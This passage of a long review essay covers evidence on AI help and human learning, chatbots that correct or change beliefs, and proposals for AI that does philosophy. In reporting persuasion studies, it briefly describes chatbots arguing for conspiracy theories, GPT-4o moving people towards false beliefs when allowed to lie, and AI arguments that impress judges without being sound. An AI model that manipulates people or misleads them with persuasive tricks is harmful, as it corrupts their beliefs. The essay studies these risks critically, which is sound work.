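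That gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, but weak participants who had AI could pass this test with its help. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

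What people asked the AI for seems to matter:

| Second experiment | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly asked the AI for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had the AI but didn't use it | 89% | 7% |
| Never had the AI | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons don't necessarily show cause and effect. But the groups had done about equally well before the AI was available, and the result matches the school experiment. In both, people who got hints did about as well as people who never had AI, but no better.

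The participants' pay also didn't depend on how many problems they solved. Someone who has just watched a machine do fractions instantly might reasonably see little point in doing three more by hand for no extra pay. If that is why participants skipped problems, they had changed their minds about what was worth doing, which may matter for learning but isn't a loss of skill.

Some AI help does improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) compared help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors and no help, with 274 people working on mathematics problems. The group with ChatGPT's help had learning gains of 17%, while the group without help had gains of less than 2%.

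### Training people instead of helping them

In August 2026, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues at Bocconi University and OpenAI published *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, a trial that compared an AI assistant with training in reasoning. They gave 1,053 first-year students 45 minutes to recommend how the university's shop could attract more alumni. Some students had ChatGPT, some had first played a game that taught causal reasoning, some had both and some had neither. The game taught players to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold and say what would show that it didn't.

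ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09, and brought students' recommendations closer to those of three experts. But ChatGPT alone didn't make students more likely to explain why their ideas would work or when they would fail. The training did, and it led to a wider variety of ideas, but it didn't raise grades. Graders tended to give lower marks to answers that discussed how a recommendation might fail. They were marking how well each answer would promote the shop, so students could get no credit for reasoning more carefully.

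Students with both kept the benefits of each. They still used what they had learned, even though the researchers had explicitly asked them to use ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) presents ChatGPT and the training as complementary, which fits the results. But the students with ChatGPT could still use it while writing the work that was graded. The trial shows that ChatGPT improved their answers, but not whether they would later reason better or worse without it. The only students who used a new skill without AI had learned it from a game that didn't involve AI.

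### Which designs help

Giving people the answer works well if the AI is reliable and only the answer matters. A taxi driver who only wants to get to the airport on time can follow good advice without understanding the reasons for it. But if he will have to decide for himself later, or check whether the AI is right, the evidence favours other designs.

Hints are safer than answers, since in the school experiment they avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused. But in two studies, people who used hints only did as well as people who worked alone, which is weak evidence that hints improve reasoning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) is more positive about an AI mentor that wouldn't give answers and asked students about their strategy. Its conclusion is about how students manage their own learning, which may help them reason better but isn't the same as better reasoning.

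Open-ended questions have less support. BIT's questioning chatbot had little effect on the standard biases, perhaps because someone who doesn't know why sunk costs are irrelevant won't work it out by being asked what matters most to her. A question that directs attention to the error, such as "Which of these costs could you still avoid?", is more likely to help.

The evidence is strongest for feedback on method. Players trained by Callaway's planning tutor still planned better without it a day later, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions may have gained something similar. In both cases, people had to attempt each problem before they saw what the AI would have done. The drawback is that the AI has to identify the right method for the problem.

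### What separates correction from persuasion

Persuasion can change a belief whether or not there is anything wrong with it, while correction should work only if the person has made a mistake. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would still have changed their mind if they had been right. GPT-4o does badly on this test when allowed to lie, because it could move people towards a false theory as easily as away from one. It does better when told to use only true claims, and GPT-5.2 does better still.

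The 2024 chatbot had instructions to talk people out of whatever conspiracy theory they named. A few people named a real one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall, and the difference from the other participants was statistically reliable, although they made up only 1.2% of cases. This is encouraging, because a chatbot that could talk people out of true beliefs just as easily would be dangerous even if most of the beliefs it attacked were false.

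It also matters whether the new belief survives once people know how the chatbot changed their minds. In the 2026 experiments, people who had heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory were then told that it had misled them, and an AI corrected its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its level before the first conversation. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later corrected false claims that chatbots had made while arguing against a theory, the fall in belief remained. But both groups last heard a correction from an AI, so the comparison doesn't show what people would conclude after hearing equally good advocates for each side.

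Even a lasting true belief may rest only on trust in the chatbot. Suppose a man thinks the Moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave in the films. If he takes a chatbot's word that the landings were real, he has a true belief, but the next chatbot may talk him out of it. If he understands that a flag keeps swinging for longer without air to slow it down, he can use that reason on the next film he sees. Researchers could find out which has happened by giving people like him new claims, some true and some false, and testing whether they have become better at telling them apart without help.

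## Correcting reasoning when no answer can be checked

Testing whether people can tell true claims from false ones requires someone who already knows which are true, as someone does for claims about the Moon landings. But there is no established answer to whether it is wrong to eat animals or whether people have free will, and no proof, calculation or later event seems likely to provide one. If an AI that reasoned better than any human told someone she was wrong about such a question, she couldn't wait to see who turned out to be right, so she would need some other reason to believe the AI.

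### Knowing things that nobody can check

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could help with these questions. The argument starts from things that people seem to know but can't verify. For example, stars that have moved beyond the part of the universe we can see still exist, and the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with fossils and memories already in place. Philosophers have also learned that some serious theories are false, such as logical positivism, which held roughly that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or some observation could test it.

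Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for answering philosophical questions correctly, and a general ability to reason came with that. If this process gave humans some philosophical knowledge, engineers who set out to build good philosophers should be able to do better. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and that even AIs that fell short would probably get closer than humans do.

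The examples don't all support this equally well. A reader replied on Forethought's site that nobody learned about the distant stars just by thinking. Physicists have a well-tested theory of how fast galaxies recede and how fast light travels, and it implies that the edge of the visible universe is only a limit on what we can see. The belief in those stars extends this theory, and ethics has no theory like that to extend. The reader thought that evidence drives moral progress too, but it is hard to say what observation would count against the view that lying is always wrong.

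A better example is the hypothesis that the universe began five minutes ago, with exactly the same fossils and memories as an old one. People reject it as arbitrary, so they are relying on a principle that no observation could confirm. If they are right to do so, some knowledge can't be checked. But almost everyone agrees about this case, so it doesn't show that anyone can know the answers to questions that have divided philosophers for centuries.

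Perhaps people have moral knowledge only because moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this couldn't explain knowledge about the nature of time or the existence of God, and that it would make an AI's job easier, since an AI could find out what people would value. That last claim is too quick, because coherent extrapolated volition depends on finding this out and nobody has worked out how.

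### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to build an AI philosopher. One is a ladder in which each generation of AI judges the next:

1. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and not on whether they reach conclusions the graders like.
2. Developers modify the AIs to earn higher grades, until they are somewhat better at philosophy than the people grading them.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

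The plan works only if judges can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they usually can, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of recent decades, did very good work than to match it. A reader of the essay objected that this was "not at all obvious."

Even if it is true of Parfit's readers, it has to stay true at every rung. Suppose the first judges can reliably recognize work up to one unit above their own level. If each later generation can also see one unit further, the ladder has no top. But if the distance halves each time, the total climb is

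1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

and no number of generations will get more than two units above the human philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that judges might eventually stop being able to recognize better work, but would find it surprising if this happened abruptly. The example shows that it needn't happen abruptly for the ladder to stall.

Judges may also reward reasoning for being impressive rather than good. A chess player who falls for a flashy but unsound move can learn from the games she loses, but a philosopher who falls for a flashy argument may never find out. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people rated a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory as better at arguing than one that criticized it. Philosophers have more training, but they would be judging arguments cleverer than any they could produce. If each round had a 95% chance of rewarding better reasoning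 over more impressive reasoning, the chance of 20 rounds in a row doing so would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Later judges might correct an early mistake, but they would have learned how to judge arguments from the judges who made it.

Grading skill instead of conclusions keeps the graders' opinions out, but it may also keep the ladder from leading to any one moral theory. The best possible Kantian might be just as skilful as the best possible utilitarian, in which case the ladder would produce ever more skilful members of both camps, who would go on disagreeing. Bentham's Bulldog replies that enough competence in biology leads people to accept evolution, and that enough competence in philosophy may similarly lead them to the true moral theory, if there is one. But biologists didn't rely on competence alone, because they could also compare evolution with fossils and living species.

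### Choosing methods by their track record

The other proposal comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI. Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising:

1. Developers train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning different rules for forming beliefs. One AI might give intuitions a lot of weight, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less closely.
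2. They test all of the AIs on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting.
3. They put the uncheckable questions to the AIs that did best, and trust the answers.

This plan has an advantage over the ladder because no human has to judge the quality of an argument. It also resembles how people came to believe in the stars they can't see, by extending a method that had worked wherever they could test it.

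The difficulty is that two methods can agree about everything checkable and still disagree about ethics:

| | On checkable questions | On moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform method | Prefer simple theories that fit the data | Prefer simple theories |
| Divided method | Prefer simple theories that fit the data | Trust firm intuitions about particular cases |

An AI that used the uniform method might conclude that only total happiness matters, while one that used the divided method might reject that conclusion because it could permit punishing an innocent man to calm a mob. Both would get the same test scores, however long the test. Someone could favour the uniform method because it applies one rule everywhere, but that assumes ethics should follow the same rules as physics, which is part of what the two AIs disagree about. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem with inferring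 what people want, since opposite goals can explain the same behaviour.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question, and that in ethics it may depend entirely on starting with the right intuitions, but replies that the plan gets us about as close as we can get. If AIs with excellent methods everywhere else still failed at philosophy, it is hard to see how we could be sure that any AI had the right answers.

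A reader thought we could do better than extrapolate from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, by asking how the two differ and adjusting for the difference. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the AIs should also have to correctly answer uncheckable questions on which we are already confident. The reader pointed out that someone still has to decide which answers are correct, and suggested also asking whether an AI's principles are plausible in themselves.

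Testing AIs against our most confident moral beliefs would catch some badly broken methods, such as one that approves of torture for fun. But it could also exclude the AIs most able to correct us. If eighteenth-century slave owners had run such a test using their own confident answers, an AI that condemned slavery would have lost marks. A test that allowed some disagreement would reduce this danger. An AI that agreed with people on 95 out of 100 moral questions would have shown that it understood the subject, so its five disagreements might be worth hearing, although the 95 agreements wouldn't prove it was right about the other five.

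### When several AIs agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several of these approaches and trusting the AIs where their answers converge. If very different methods lead to the same conclusion, the best explanation may be that the conclusion is true.

Agreement among AIs is stronger evidence when the AIs are more independent of each other. In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that an AI without feelings couldn't see why pain is bad, and answers that AIs pick up human intuitions from the writing in their training data. Current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. But if AIs get their intuitions from that writing, ten AIs that agree about pain may only be repeating the same human sources, in which case their agreement shouldn't count as ten independent judgments.

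Developers could train the AIs on different texts to make them more independent. But removing most human writing about morality might also remove what the AIs need to understand the subject. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building conscious AIs if moral knowledge turns out to require consciousness, but nobody knows how to check whether an AI is conscious either.

AIs might also converge on a view because it is easy to make consistent. Bentham's Bulldog notes that reflection may only make beliefs more coherent, so an AI with the wrong starting points could end up with coherent but false beliefs, like the gambler who believes in fate.

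Human philosophers, at least, have not converged. The philosopher Dan Kaufman (2026) argues in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* that they never will, because every significant question in the subject has divided credible thinkers for millennia. A commenter called this a selection effect. Philosophers used to ask whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, and these questions moved to other subjects once people made progress on them.

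That is a good reply to Kaufman. But much of this progress came from finding ways to test the answers, which suggests that AI might help most by making some philosophical questions checkable. The progress gives less reason to trust an AI on questions that still can't be checked.

### Wei Dai on metaphilosophy

People can train an AI to do something well if they can recognize success or explain what it consists of. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, doubts that anyone can do either for philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai compared philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators at the time produced impressive pictures but often gave people six fingers or two thumbs.

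| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Can people easily tell good work from bad? | Yes | No |
| Can people explain what makes it good? | Yes | No |
| Can people quickly produce more good examples? | Yes, by taking photographs | No |

Dai expected developers to solve the hands problem. Philosophy has the same shortage of good examples and a lot of unhelpful writing labelled "philosophy", but it has none of the features that make the hands problem manageable. An AI might therefore be superhuman at science but poor at philosophy. Dai proposes metaphilosophy as a remedy, the study of what philosophers are doing and what makes their reasoning correct. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with the largest questions about the future.

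People corrected each other's arguments long before anyone had a theory of argument, just as they spoke grammatically before anyone wrote a grammar. This counts against the idea that a full theory must exist before people can correct reasoning. But children learn to speak among people who already speak well and notice their mistakes, while in philosophy, Dai argues, the teachers can't be sure who reasons well.

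Apparent progress could make things worse. Dai wrote that almost nobody trusted AIs to do philosophy at the time because they were so bad at it, but that if they later seemed much better without being so, many people would start to trust them and be hard to dissuade. Dai also suggested training a model purely to persuade, then using it to work out how to remove persuasive tricks from another model while leaving the valid reasoning. Nobody has shown that this would work, but it addresses the right problem, since such tricks can easily mislead a judge who can't check the answer.

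In the discussion of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, one commenter argued that people reason badly about abstract matters without regular feedback from reality, and expected to learn more about philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation. The same commenter suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai agreed this was possible and wished more people studied it. If there is no correct way, an AI could still show people that they contradict themselves, but it couldn't tell them that their whole approach was wrong.

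Another reader raised the long-standing division between analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument, and admirers of writers such as Jacques Derrida. Each side may think the other's best work is hardly philosophy. If analytic philosophers stood on the first rung of the ladder, the AI at the top might seem superhuman to them and worthless to their rivals. Dai's partial plan was to work out what both sides are doing and then decide what to do next. If that failed, Dai expected AI developers to follow their own taste in philosophy and everyone else to hope for the best.

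### When an AI calls a moral intuition a bias

Bentham's Bulldog hopes that superintelligent AIs won't share ordinary human biases, such as the tendency to neglect the scale of a problem because we can't picture large numbers. Current models still show some human biases, but suppose a future one doesn't.

A woman is certain that it would be wrong to let one person die to spare any number of other people an hour's headache. The AI tells her that she can't picture a billion headaches and would feel the same about a thousand, and that her certainty is therefore just insensitivity to scale.

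The AI is correcting her only if it is right about two claims, one psychological and one ethical. The first is that she holds her view because large numbers fail to move her. The second is that headaches add up, so that enough of them would be worse than a death. If they don't add up this way, she ought to give the same answer for a thousand headaches as for a billion, and the AI is calling a correct response a bias.

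She can test the psychological claim herself, by answering some further questions on different days so that she doesn't just match her earlier answers:

| Question | If large numbers don't move her | If she thinks headaches can't outweigh a death |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent one death or a thousand headaches? | The death | The death |
| Prevent one death or a billion headaches? | The death | The death |
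| How much would she give to prevent a thousand headaches, and how much to prevent a billion? | About the same | Much more for the billion |
| How much would she give to prevent a hundred deaths, and how much to prevent a million? | About the same | Much more for the million |

The AI's evidence comes from the top two rows, where both explanations predict the same answers. If she responds to scale in the bottom two rows, the accusation of bias looks weak. If she doesn't, the AI has found a fault in her thinking. Even then, she might be bad with large numbers and still be right about headaches.

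The AI could try to help her grasp the number by pointing out that a billion hours is about 114,000 years. That comparison is vivid but not neutral, because nobody in the story has a headache for 114,000 years, and people who share her view think the mistake is adding up pain across separate people.

A better approach would be to give her an argument. The philosopher Alastair Norcross defended one of this kind in 1997. Suppose the AI asks her to compare each outcome below with the one above it:

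| Harm | Number of people who suffer it |
|---|---|
| Death | 1 |
| Paralysis for life | 100 |
| Loss of a hand | 10,000 |
| A broken leg | 1 million |
| A week of flu | 100 million |
| An hour's headache | 10 billion |

At each step, a hundred people suffer a milder harm in place of each person who suffered the previous one. She may well think each outcome is worse than the one before. If "worse than" is transitive, her judgments imply that ten billion headaches are worse than one death, and she has contradicted herself.

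She can check this much, and Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building an AI philosophy system that would make such checks easier. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes their prototype, which states the premises of each argument and how they are supposed to support its conclusion, and uses Lean to check arguments in formal language. She could use Lean to confirm that her judgements about the five steps, together with transitivity, contradict her original view, but not to decide which of them to give up. She might decide that no number of headaches is as bad as a week of flu for 100 million people, or reject transitivity.

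She should also ask whether the AI is being even-handed. If large numbers make intuitions unreliable, that casts doubt on both her view about headaches and her comparison of 10,000 lost hands with a million broken legs. The AI could instead ask her to compare one lost hand with a hundred broken legs, but the argument would then also have to assume that the comparison stays the same however many other people are suffering.

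She could also have a second AI defend her intuition as well as it can. If each AI can persuade her in turn, her latest opinion mostly reflects which one she spoke to last. Another check is to ask an AI to write down, before any discussion, which of her moral views she would abandon after a month of thought, and not read its predictions until the month is over. If its predictions were mostly right, that would show that the AI understands how she reflects, and she would have more reason to take seriously its claim that she would eventually change her mind about headaches. It wouldn't show that her reflection leads to the truth.

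An AI whose answers never show insensitivity to scale might still be wrong about the ethics. To train this "bias" out of a model, developers have to decide which answers count as biased. If they penalize the model every time a larger number makes no difference to its answer, they will have trained it to answer as if minor harms such as headaches add up, so its later answers will not be evidence that such harms do add up.

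Some corrections in this area are much easier to accept. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham described asking Claude to grade 49 answers to an ethics exam question that he had also graded. He reported that Claude did better, and that he had missed things and been more lenient when the handwriting was neat. No proof establishes the right grade for an ethics answer, but Braham could recognize his mistake by his own standards because he already believed that handwriting shouldn't affect the grade, whereas the woman doesn't already believe that headaches add up.

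### Advice that people can't understand

She can at least understand the AI's argument. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a superintelligent AI would have options that don't fit human concepts well. Because nobody can give an example of an option that humans couldn't conceive of, Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who serve ants and write memoirs about it.

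In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse. In a third, the humans try to do what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides, after some controversy, that the ants would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so engineers start building them spaceships.

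Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the options would be very different creatures. The council's method resembles coherent extrapolated volition, applied to ants that differ enormously from their idealized selves. The example of the ants that can't understand disease is closer to the problem of correction, because an AI can correct a person's reasoning only if she can follow the reasons it gives. If she can't, it can only give her a verdict, and she has to decide whether to trust it.

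People may not be much like ants, since they have language and can learn for years. Conitzer considers the possibility that humans could follow anything that matters with enough help, but sees no grounds for confidence in it. People still have little intuitive understanding of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it. But physicists use it successfully because experiments confirm its predictions, so knowledge doesn't always require intuitive understanding.

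*Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, containing 337 results on open problems in mathematics. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called what she read "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", but said there was a lot to learn from it. A proof checker can confirm that such a proof is sound. An argument about ethics that is equally hard to read might be just as good, but people would have no comparable way to check it.

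Conitzer thinks much depends on whether moral realism is true. If there are moral facts, a superintelligent AI is more likely than we are to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving moral questions to it. But whether moral realism is true is itself a philosophical question. Conitzer suggests that getting a superintelligent AI to do what we want may be "philosophy-complete", meaning doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. This needn't be a reason to give up, since computer scientists often find good approximate methods for problems they can't solve perfectly.

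### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

Daily Nous reported the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that journals should reject philosophy written by AI. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often can't judge every detail, so they also need evidence about how good the evidence is. They have some reason to think a view deserves attention if an expert chose the words, but less reason if the expert merely approved a language model's words, because it is much easier to agree with a text than to write one.

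Schwitzgebel's remark about nodding along also applies to the woman with the firm intuition. If she reads the AI's argument and finds it convincing, she may only have nodded along. To find out, she could put the argument away and try to write it out from memory, along with the strongest objection she can think of.

Dale Miller objected in the comments that publication in a leading journal is strong evidence that a paper is worth reading, so it matters much less who wrote it. Another commenter replied that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any reviewer. Both points are reasonable, but Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models. If AIs became better philosophers than people, AI authorship would be a reason to read a paper. But readers would need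 a track record to know that this had happened, and it is hard to say what would count as one in philosophy.

When a human philosopher's writing was hard to follow, a third commenter used to assume that it made sense and was worth the struggle. With a difficult passage by Claude, the commenter no longer knew whether there was anything to understand. Presumably, both a bad AI philosopher and one much better than any human would write many difficult passages.

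### How philosophers judge AI's work now

In the summer of 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein says he worked with Claude "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". This shows that Claude can write publishable philosophy under close direction, but not that it can find a good thesis by itself.

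*Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (Svensson, 2026) reports more than 340 comments on Goldstein's account, from philosophers who were either furious or delighted. The journal then banned AI-authored content on the grounds that journals exist partly to identify talented researchers and that there are few other ways to do this (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*). A journal could give that reason even if AI wrote better philosophy than people.

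Most AI-written submissions seem much weaker. In a discussion on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the editor Kenny Easwaran said that of about a dozen papers he suspected of being largely AI-written, only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He thinks such a paper could be worthwhile, so hostility to AI probably doesn't explain his judgment. However, his count may leave out the best AI-written papers because he didn't suspect them.

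Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran an AI detector on a sample of 11,954 published papers and estimated that about 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The estimate depends on the detector and on how many false alarms one accepts, and it doesn't measure how much the AI contributed to the ideas. Authors have little incentive to disclose this, because admitting to AI use can damage their reputations (*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, 2025).

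*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a small study in which researchers followed 16 philosophers for three years and asked them to assess anonymous answers to philosophical questions. As the philosophers got to know AI better, they gave it more credit for formal competence but became stricter about what counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their standards to protect their profession, or they may equally have discovered, by reading fluent but empty answers, that they had never valued fluency. Either way, people whose standards change as the AI improves would be uncertain judges for the first rung of a ladder.

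The largest public test so far is an essay competition that Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore organized in 2026. It aims to measure AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community" (quoted in Weinberg, 2026, *A Request from an AI*). AI had to write most of each essay, and entrants had to explain how they produced it. Autonomous AI agents could enter if a human handled the correspondence. Entries closed on 31 October, and a panel that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

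A brilliant winning essay would show that AI can impress leading philosophers, but the judges can't check whether its conclusions are true. Their individual scores could be more informative than the prizes. If experts with different philosophical views independently favoured the same essays, that would be some evidence that they can recognize good philosophy, as the ladder requires. If their rankings differed widely, it would be hard to know what an AI was learning from their grades.
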